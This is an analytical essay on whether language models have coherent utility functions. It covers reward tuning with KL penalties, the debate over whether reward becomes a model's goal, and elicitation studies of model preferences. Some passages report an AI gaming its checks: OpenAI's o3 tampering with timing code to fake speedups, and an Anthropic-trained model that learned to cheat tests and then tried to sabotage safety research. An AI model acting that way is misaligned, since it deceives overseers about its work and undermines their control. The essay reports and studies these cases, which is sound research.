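During text prediction, the training program charges the model a loss of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text includes many stories about rival shopkeepers, and in 90% of them the shopkeeper keeps the price high while in 10% he undercuts. If the model gives the high price probability $q$, its average loss at that point in the story is

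$$-0.9\log q-0.1\log(1-q).$$

The loss is lowest at $q=0.9$, where it equals 0.33. At $q=0.99$ it rises to 0.47, and a model that gave the high price a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss, because one shopkeeper in ten undercuts. For any text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, so training pushes the model towards *calibration*, meaning that events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time.

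An agent that preferred the high price would choose it every time. The calibrated model chooses it nine times in ten, but that figure doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers high prices. Suppose 90% of the stories come from writers whose shopkeepers never undercut, and 10% from writers whose shopkeepers always do. If the phrase "crush the competition" is nine times as common in the stories with undercutting, adding it to the prompt lowers the odds of a high price from 9:1 to 1:1, and the best prediction becomes 50%. The prediction changes because the model revises its estimate of which kind of story it is continuing, while the writers' preferences stay the same.

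Some AI safety researchers call a base model a *simulator* for this reason. A traffic simulation can contain drivers who are trying to get home without the program itself having that goal. Similarly, a base model can continue a story about a ruthless trader or a generous one, and its loss depends only on how well it predicts the text. Better prediction doesn't make the characters more rational, because a model that predicts a bad negotiator well will reproduce his mistakes.

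The accuracy of a base model's predictions is not its utility function. An agent that valued accuracy would have reason to write dull, repetitive text, since that makes the next token easy to predict. Text prediction gives the model no such incentive, because the training text is fixed and the model's output never affects what comes next. After training, nobody calculates the loss. Even if the model did value accurate predictions, an economist could learn nothing about prices from that preference.

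Another criticism is that the term "simulator" overstates what the network does, since a network can achieve a low loss through statistical shortcuts, without modelling the writer or the scene in any detail. This is a fair objection to the name, but the argument about rankings requires only that the probabilities be roughly calibrated.

The argument applies only to choices across many prompts, so a prompt that specifies one consistent character could still produce coherent choices as long as the text keeps to that character. It also relies on calibration, which a finite network only approximates, and only on text that resembles its training data.

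The blog post *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* recommends describing language models by their probabilities of moving from one state to the next instead of by utility functions, partly because their output is random. Randomness alone is a weak reason, since random utility models are designed to handle it. A better reason, given in a reader's comment under the post, is that developers train these models on miscellaneous text and snippets of people acting, not on full sequences of actions by a rational agent.

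### Adding a reward

A developer can rank outputs by giving each output $x$ a reward $r(x)$, then train the model to make its average reward as high as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the outputs that tie for the top. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so a model tuned to write good poems would write the same poem every time. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which milder versions of the problem appear as repetitive or less fluent text.

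The standard remedy is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is often a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, but it is simplest to take it to be the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for output $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is the tuned model's, the distance between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

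It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Tuning then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $b$ is the weight of the penalty.

To find the best policy, start with a guess:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b},\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the guess:

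$$r(x)=b\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+b\log Z.$$

Now substitute this into $J$. The terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=b\log Z-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. So the guess is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result the same way for whole sequences of actions.

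Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating. The base model supplies the prior and the reward plays the part of evidence, which is stronger when $b$ is small. An economist will recognise something else in it. Since $\pi_0(x)=e^{\log \pi_0(x)}$, the formula is the same as

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{e^{u(x)/b}}{\sum_y e^{u(y)/b}},\qquad u(x)=r(x)+b\log\pi_0(x).$$

This is the logit rule, with $1/b$ as the precision. A perfectly tuned model therefore behaves like a noisy utility maximiser, but its effective utility is the reward plus a bonus for outputs the base model was likely to write.

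Suppose a model has to cooperate or defect, as in the pricing game where a firm can keep its price high or undercut its rival. Cooperating earns a reward of 0.5, defecting earns 1.0, and the base model cooperates with probability 0.9. At $b=0.5$, the weight on cooperating is $0.9\times e^{1}=2.45$ and the weight on defecting is $0.1\times e^{2}=0.74$, so the tuned model cooperates with probability $2.45/3.19$, or about 77%. The table gives the results for other values of $b$.

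| Base model cooperates | $b$ | Effective utility of cooperating | Effective utility of defecting | Tuned model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 77% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1% |

In the top row, the developer rewards defection twice as much as cooperation and tunes the model perfectly, but the model still mostly cooperates. With these rewards and this base model, it defects more often than it cooperates only when $b$ is below about 0.23.

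The third row has the same reward and penalty as the first, so the encoded utility is the same. Only the base probability differs, and a rewording such as "crush the competition" could cause that. Cooperation falls from 77% to 27%, and the effective utilities revealed by the model's choices swap places. An economist who fitted a utility function to the model's choices under the first wording would predict the wrong majority choice under the second.

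The size of the rewards matters too. In the example, doubling both rewards while keeping $b$ at 0.5 lowers cooperation from 77% to 55%, even though doubling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Tuning a model for a given utility function therefore also requires choosing the function's scale relative to the penalty.

If the economist can query both models, she can separate the reward from the base model's tendencies. In the example, the log odds of cooperating are 2.20 in the base model and 1.20 in the tuned one. Multiplying the difference by $b$ gives 0.5, the reward advantage of defecting. She could not have found this from the tuned model's choices alone, or even worked out which option had the higher reward. The method also requires her to know $b$ and to trust that training reached the optimum.

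### What the formula leaves out

Training can stop well before the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the shortfall in the objective is exactly $b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the second term in the derivation above. When $b$ is small, the shortfall can be tiny even when behaviour is still some way from optimal. At $b=0.1$, the untuned base model scores 0.55 on the objective and the best policy scores 0.78. A model that cooperates 20% of the time achieves about 95% of the available gain but cooperates more than three times as often as the formula predicts.

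Reinforcement learning can also fail when the model rarely tries the behaviour that would earn more reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average reward. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the comparison gives no training signal. Suppose the base model defects only once in a thousand attempts. A group of eight will then contain no defection about 99% of the time, so training will rarely have a chance to reinforce defection, even if it earns a higher reward.

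*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) sets up a controlled test of this kind of learning. A model has to get out of a room within a limited number of steps, and after each failure it must decide whether to try the same thing again or switch. The limit is shorter than the 20 steps allowed in the model's earlier training games, because with 20 steps every attempt could succeed and there would be nothing to learn from. The test uses no KL penalty. It compares the trained model with the best possible policy, which can be calculated exactly in such a small world but not for a chatbot's answers to open-ended requests.

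Korbak and colleagues acknowledge an experiment that their Bayesian account doesn't explain, in which average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL distance throughout tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The base model's influence is therefore harder to remove than it looks, because a developer who sets $b$ to zero but stops early may still get a model close to the base model.

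#### Tuning with little or no penalty

Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have weakened or dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports on an openly documented family of models, calls removing it common practice and says that doing so led to neither unstable training nor over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the two graphics processors used for training didn't have enough memory to hold a reference model as well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can work better. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a penalty weight of 0.001 in its experiments.

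Under the formula, a weight that small means the base model's habits should hardly matter. In the cooperation example, the reward would outweigh the base model's preference by a factor of about $e^{500}$, so a model tuned this way to the optimum would defect essentially every time under either wording. This is the best case for the economist's assumption, because a model with no penalty and unlimited training would maximise its reward.

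But even without the penalty, training starts from the base model and learns only from attempts the current model happens to make. *FIPO* (2026) describes an analysis in which reinforcement learning left the model's next-token probabilities identical at over 98% of the steps in its answers and changed them only at a few critical tokens. Those tokens could include the one that sets the price, so a small change to the text can still change economic behaviour substantially.

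Different outputs can also tie for the highest reward. In mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so thousands of different solutions earn the maximum. Similarly, a pricing reward of 1 for any price below the rival's would make 1.91 and 1.47 equally good. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't determine which one the model should choose, so the choice depends on the base model and on chance in training.

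Dropping the penalty also has drawbacks. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without it for models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the model did better at most stages of training on a test of mathematical reasoning, but it did worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. A developer who wants a broadly useful model therefore has a reason to keep some penalty for moving away from the original model.

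In 2026 several developers began to build that link in another way. Yumo Xu describes four model reports from that year (MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeek-V4) in which developers merged specialist models by *on-policy distillation*. The model being trained writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a specialist "teacher". According to the DeepSeek-V4 report, as quoted by the AI infrastructure company VESSL AI, this method drew on more than ten teachers and entirely replaced the stage in which the previous version had learned from mixed rewards. In its last stage of training, the model therefore learns to imitate several other models, each with its own reward, rather than to maximise a single reward that an economist could write down as its encoded utility. The function that fits its choices on coding tasks may then be largely unrelated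 to the one that fits its choices in conversation.

#### Rewards for text, and unfamiliar inputs

The $r(x)$ in the formula scores an output, while an economist's utility function is defined on outcomes. If a model recommends a price, a human rater can judge whether the advice sounds sensible, but she doesn't see next quarter's profit. Her judgement is also noisy, and Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

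The rewards in *DeepSeek-V3.2* show how mixed the encoded utility can be. For reasoning and agent tasks, the developers combined a score for the result, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, another model graded the answers against criteria written for each prompt. Some of the agent tasks come closer to rewarding outcomes in the economist's sense. In one, the model plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou by querying a database, and a program checks the plan against rules about budgets and ratings. The score still depends on whether the plan passes the check, since no trip takes place.

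The formula also holds separately for each prompt. It gives the best probabilities for prompts used in training, assuming the network can adjust the probabilities for each prompt freely. For any other prompt, the objective doesn't directly constrain the model, and its behaviour depends on how the network generalises. Companies deploy pricing agents in markets that training did not cover, so economists need to know what the network learned as well as what its reward was.

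### Does tuning install the reward as a goal?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, contrary to the economist's picture, training a model on a reward usually doesn't make the reward its goal. In the methods he discusses, which include those commonly used to tune language models, the training program uses the reward, a number, to adjust the network so that the computations that led to a high-scoring action are more likely to run again in similar situations. It doesn't follow that any of those computations were about reward.

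In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. As the system does this, its network is processing information such as where the rubbish is and how to reach the bin, so the button strengthens habits of finding rubbish and taking it there. The system may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but nothing in its history has strengthened a habit of seeking button presses. If it now cares about tidy rooms, pressing the button itself would only train it to stop tidying.

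Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet people want many other things. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy typically assume that the learner tries every action often enough, which no real-world system could survive.

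All of this is compatible with the derivation of the KL formula, which identifies the probabilities that score best. Many different networks could produce those probabilities on the training prompts, possibly including the pricing agent that has learned only to undercut its rival.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on Turner's essay. He accepted that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything. But he argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will outperform trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour reward-seeking. His argument depends on cases where earning reward and completing the task call for different actions. Steve Byrnes replied that a system may settle on completing tasks before it meets any such cases, and may then avoid them. Lukas Finnveden countered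 that small differences of this kind are everywhere with human raters, because a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

Finnveden's point seems especially relevant to chatbots, whose developers have relied on human ratings for years. It applies less to mathematics problems with a reliable answer key, where solving the problem and earning the reward are almost the same. Turner says he hasn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would affect his argument. That is a serious gap here, because such a model has been trained on a lot of text about rewards, graders and tests before tuning begins.

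If Christiano is right, a pricing agent tuned on human ratings would set the price it expects a rater to approve of. If Turner is right, it would follow whatever pricing habits its training strengthened. Neither view predicts the profit-maximising price, unless the developer used profit as the reward or the agent's habits happen to match that price.

#### Learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had already distinguished the objective used in training from the objective of the trained system. The paper considers networks that run their own search, comparing possible actions by some internal standard. Training shapes that standard, but the standard may differ from the reward. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, commented that the paper already contained Turner's basic point. Turner replied that it still described the reward as an objective, which he thinks misleads people about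 what reward does. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology.

For an economist, the more important difference between the two positions is whether the network has a utility function at all. A network with an internal search and a fixed standard would have one in a quite literal sense, though perhaps not the one its designer intended. In his replies, Turner instead expects a collection of rules of thumb that different situations activate, at least until late in training. Such a network might pursue profit when the prompt mentions shareholders and fairness when it mentions customers, with no overall standard for trading one against the other. The installation and fidelity claims would then both fail.

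The forum post *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* distinguishes training from deployment. Feedback during training changes what a system is disposed to do. A deployed system with fixed weights no longer receives reward and only selects actions. If it still pursues reward, it must have learned to represent reward, or something like it, and to act on that representation.

#### When the learned goal is the wrong one

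*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designer didn't intend. In a well-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

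This is close to Turner's case of the red object. The reward was correct in every training level, but the agent learned something else that had always coincided with the reward. The experiment can't show whether the agent wanted to reach the end or had a habit of moving right, because both produce the same behaviour in those levels. Either way, a utility function copied from the reward would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly in training and badly afterwards. The agent was a small network that learned the game from scratch, so the result shows that this failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens in language models.

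*Reward hacking* is a different failure, in which the reward itself is flawed and a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that this can happen when developers optimise a learned approximation of what they want, which might, for example, ignore side effects. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes tampered with the code that timed its work when METR asked it to make a program run faster. Asked afterwards whether the user would have wanted this, the model said no.

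Such behaviour is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's essay. He defines a reward optimiser as one that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that fakes its running time has chosen the score over the task, but the model METR tested did this only in some runs, and so not reliably. METR also wasn't training the model, so no reward was at stake. The model may have been pursuing a high score for its own sake, repeating tricks that had worked in training, or taking the prompt's description of the scoring too literally. If it was taking the prompt too literally, its behaviour would reflect the prompted objective and wouldn't show that it had any goal of its own.

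In a later experiment at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks whose tests it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as trying to sabotage AI safety research. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions used the same scoring procedure, so an economist could not have predicted this difference from the reward alone.

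## Whether language models choose coherently between outcomes, budgets and lotteries

The reward used in tuning doesn't determine how a model will behave, so an economist who wants to know its preferences has to look at its choices. The most direct method is *elicitation*, in which the economist describes two options, asks the model to pick one, and repeats this with many pairs until there are enough answers to check whether they fit a single ranking.

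### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

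The researchers asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. By default, their procedure uses about 9,000 comparisons to fit the utilities and chooses each next pair by how informative the answer is likely to be.

They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which is a random utility model with bell-shaped noise. Each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a spread $s$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, the model first combines their spreads into $S=\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}$. The probability of choosing $x$ is then

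$$P(x\text{ over }y)=F\big((m_x-m_y)/S\big),$$

with $F(z)$ standing for the chance that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. For example, suppose a gift of $5,000 has an average utility of 0.9, a coffee mug has 0.3, and both have a spread of 0.5. The gap of 0.6 divided by the combined spread of 0.71 is 0.85, so the model should choose the money about 80% of the time. The fitting program adjusts the averages and spreads until such predictions come close to the observed frequencies.

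The researchers tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had kept out of the fitting. In 92.0% of these pairs, GPT-4o usually chose the outcome with the higher utility. The same procedure gave 50.3% for a program that answers at random. In the largest models, preference cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, while a chooser that settled each pair with one coin toss would produce them in a quarter of triples.

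Both results were stronger in more capable models. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

They also tested lotteries, some with stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and others where the model had to infer the odds, such as those of an upcoming election result. If the model maximises expected utility, the fitted utility of the even chance should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and of nothing. The average departure from this rule was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

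This is a trend across models, so it doesn't show that even the best of them satisfies the independence axiom. The test also depends on an assumption about the shape of the noise. Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only their order, and the Thurstonian model estimates the distances between them from how often the language model switches its choice. If the real noise has a different shape, the halfway point will be in the wrong place.

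The most direct evidence for the installation claim came from *linear probes*, simple formulas that the researchers trained to predict an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion they came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities. So the larger network contains information that an observer can use to predict its choices, but a probe can't show whether the network itself uses that information to choose.

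### Exchange rates between lives

The study's most controversial results compare human lives. Arctotherium's *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* repeats the finding that GPT-4o values "the lives of Nigerians at roughly 20x the lives of Americans". Pakistanis and Indians came next, while Germans and Britons ranked just above Americans.

Researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade twenty American lives for one Nigerian life, but they did not observe it making that choice. GPT-4o chose between outcomes that involved various numbers of people from various countries, and the researchers fitted a curve for each country in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people. They then worked out which numbers gave equal utility.

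The logarithm makes the exchange rate very sensitive to small differences in utility. If two countries have curves $a\ln N+b_1$ and $a\ln N+b_2$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$. With $a=0.2$, a utility gap of 0.6 gives a rate of about 20, and a gap of 0.3 gives about 4.5. In the Thurstonian example above, a gap of 0.6 meant only that the model chose the better outcome 80% of the time.

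It is also unclear what the model was choosing between. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the state of the world. News that ten people in some country survived an illness might suggest something about that country's hospitals. To reduce this problem, the researchers specified that the people would otherwise have died, but the prompt still doesn't say that choosing one group means letting the other die. A critic who reran the questions with a reworded template found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. In the same discussion, a co-author of the study accepted that the models have no single utility function, and said letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

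The rates are therefore reasonable evidence of a bias in quick answers to one kind of question, but poor evidence of how GPT-4o would distribute medical aid. An economist modelling an aid agency that uses GPT-4o shouldn't assume a ratio of 20.

#### Forced answers and the order of options

The instruction to answer only "A" or "B" causes a further problem, because a model with no preference still has to name one. If it always says "A" in that case, it picks the parrot ten times out of ten when the parrot comes first and never when the parrot comes second. The average is 50%, the same as if it had tossed a coin each time.

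Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options to account for framing effects. This is sensible if position only breaks ties, since people who are indifferent also have to pick something. But if position can overturn real preferences, the average doesn't describe what a user who asks once will see, because that user gets the answer for only one order. Several experiments from 2026 help show which is happening.

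### Improving an option

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the preferences found in *Utility Engineering* carry over to slightly different options. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer A+ to B, where A+ is A with more of what makes it desirable.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions from worst to best, with the original in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions. People checked them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each step was a real improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. The researchers then compared every version with the same 30 statements in 16 model configurations, repeating each comparison 20 times and swapping the order halfway through.

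When asked directly, the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time on average. But when the researchers compared each of the seven versions with an outside statement, the win rate rose or stayed level from each version to the next better one in only 59.5% of cases. The worst of these failures are cycles, in which A+ beats A, A beats B, and B beats A+.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the win rate never fell, for the models tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

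| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that size doesn't. Their evidence on size is a reasonable challenge to the earlier trend, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0 without reasoning. Reasoning helped the GPT-5.4 models a lot and two other models a little, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

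However, the measure can be both too strict and too lenient. It counts any dip as a failure, even a fall in the win rate from 50% to 48% at a single step of a ladder. Many such dips are not cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time and A+ beats B 80% of the time, the model breaks strong stochastic transitivity but still usually chooses correctly.

However, a model that always chose the outside statement, no matter how good the ladder's outcome became, would get a perfect score, because a win rate that never changes passes. This matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score but notably flat average win rates from the bottom of the ladders to the top. At the other extreme, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1, even though its choices clearly followed the ladders' general direction. The researchers calculated its win rates from the probabilities it assigned to the answers, so even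 a tiny dip could count against it.

The scores therefore do not reliably rank the models by coherence. The experiment does show that the models respond to improvements, but irregularly. Given one win and one loss from new comparisons, a simple formula that used an outcome's position on its ladder assigned the win a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the positions.

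Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence varied by subject. With reasoning, average coherence was 89% for ladders about life and species but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, which is plausible. But the final set had four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few oddly written ladders could produce the same pattern.

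### One ranking or several

A model that chooses inconsistently might have one ranking and a lot of noise, or it might switch between rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

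The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that choices always satisfy if they come from a single ranking with the same independent noise on every item. For each triple of items, the researchers measured how far the model's choices fell short of this condition. They then simulated how large the average shortfall would be if the model had one ranking and the shortfall came only from the limited number of samples.

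The real shortfalls were larger, even when the researchers held the prompt wording and option order fixed. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. It was tiny in some other cases, such as 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

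The simulation is approximate because it uses each item's average win rate in place of its unknown utility, which works best when the utilities are close together. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* also lets the noise differ between items, so it too can break the strong condition. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 and a spread of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of only 0.1. B then beats C almost always, so the strong condition requires A to beat C nearly 100% of the time, but A does so only 75% of the time. A cycle like the one with the athlete is more damaging, because in any Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher average utility wins more than half the time.

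#### A parliament inside the model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model resembles a parliament, drawing one of several rankings each time it answers and following that ranking with some noise. A model that imitated one of three people at random would work the same way, and its choices could form cycles even though each person is coherent.

They tested the idea by fitting a mixture of up to five rankings, then using it to predict the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and it helped most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

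The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, although the fitting method becomes unreliable at around five. Gemma 4 31B needed one, which favoured saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. It needed about three for jokes.

The researchers also fitted the mixture to people's answers to the same moral dilemmas. One ranking accounted for 59% of the choices and resembled Gemma 4's. Another accounted for 26% and protected doctors and executives at the expense of children. Several rankings are expected in answers from many different people but are more surprising in a single model.

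The factual tasks suggest that not all of this variety reflects competing values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the DeepSeek model's main ranking placed it 41st out of 50, and two of its other rankings placed it third. City size is a matter of fact, so the model seems to have an unstable belief about Denver. A pricing agent could have similarly unstable beliefs about a rival's costs.

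Switching between rankings cannot explain all of the excess shortfall, because Gemma 4 had only one ranking on the moral dilemmas and its excess shortfall there was still 3.3 points. The model may give weight to different features in different comparisons, such as age when one person is a child and profession when neither is.

### Moral principles and the danger of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for rankings in smaller sets of choices. They described violations of seven moral principles, including loyalty, sanctity and care for others' feelings, and asked five models which of two violations was worse. Each model faced six sets of violations, each in two orders, for 60 sets of choices in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's first output token, so they didn't need to ask the same question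 repeatedly.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets still passed when the researchers required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability in every choice. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the majority test on 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% test on 6.

The figure of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues present it as evidence of partial and unstable structure. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of them form a ranking. A model that settled each pair at random would produce a ranking in about one set in 400.

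The effect of order is the more serious problem. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one set, Grok originally ranked physical harm as the worst violation, but with the order reversed it ranked physical harm second from last, and the rest of the ranking was nearly reversed too. A strong tendency to choose the first option could cause this. If the pairs always listed the principles in the same overall sequence, that tendency would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the pairs would produce the opposite one. Position therefore does more than break ties, at least for some models on moral questions.

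#### A test that covers every random utility model

Wasson and colleagues also checked whether each set of choices could come from *any* mixture of rankings. Such a mixture can include more rankings than the handful in the parliament model, but it still limits which choices are possible. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, at least 80% of the mixture must rank A above B and B above C. The model must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that does so only 60% of the time fails this test, even though its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

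Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This matters for the earlier studies because no random utility model can exactly reproduce the 47 sets that failed. Each draw of noise in such a model puts all the options in some order, so the model is a mixture of rankings. This holds for Thurstonian models with any spreads and for the mixtures fitted by Chawla and colleagues. These models may still come close, since a count of passes and failures doesn't show how large the failures were.

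Four of the five models passed once the researchers averaged each model's probabilities across its 12 sets. The average rankings of these four were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last in all of them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

Averaging across sets of data can hide a cycle. Suppose that in one set a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 45%, which is a cycle. In another set the figures are 60%, 60% and 95%. The averages are 75%, 75% and 70%, which fit the ranking A, B, C even though half of the data contained a cycle.

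If the differences between sets are accidents of wording, averaging removes them and gets closer to what the model values. The average may then be enough for an economist who wants to forecast the average of thousands of decisions. But a firm that asks for one decision under one prompt gets the behaviour of an individual set.

### How a 92% fit leaves room for incoherence

The high scores in *Utility Engineering* are compatible with the failures found in 2026, mainly because most pairs in a large and varied set of outcomes are easy to choose between. Almost any chooser will take $5,000 over a coffee mug, and each such choice that a ranking predicts correctly raises its score.

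A model could rank 500 outcomes and always follow that ranking when two outcomes are more than 40 places apart, but settle each closer pair by a coin toss. About 15% of all pairs are this close, and the ranking would predict half of those choices correctly by luck, so it would predict about 92% of all choices. Cycles would appear in about 0.9% of random triples, because most triples contain outcomes that are far apart.

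These numbers are close to those Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o's accuracy and for cycles in the largest models. This doesn't show that real models choose by coin toss in this way, and the researchers didn't select their pairs purely at random. But the reported scores are consistent with a model that has no stable preference between an outcome and its 80 nearest neighbours.

The later tests concentrate on such difficult cases. Neighbouring versions on a ladder differ by one small improvement, and the moral sets compare only violations of similar severity. The later tests are also stricter, because strong stochastic transitivity and the mixture test constrain the exact probabilities, whereas predicting the majority choice in a pair requires only a probability on the correct side of 50%.

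An economist needs to know where her application lies on this scale. A utility function fitted to broad outcomes may reliably predict that a purchasing agent will reject a terrible offer. But competing suppliers tend to offer similar products at similar prices, and the evidence for a single ranking is weakest when options are that close.

### Choices about money

Early experiments on economic choices used narrower tasks. Mazeika and colleagues cite studies including Chen and others (2023) as evidence that language models can act rationally in small, constrained problems, such as a handful of budget allocations. But a model, like the half-and-half spending program, can pass such a test without deliberating.

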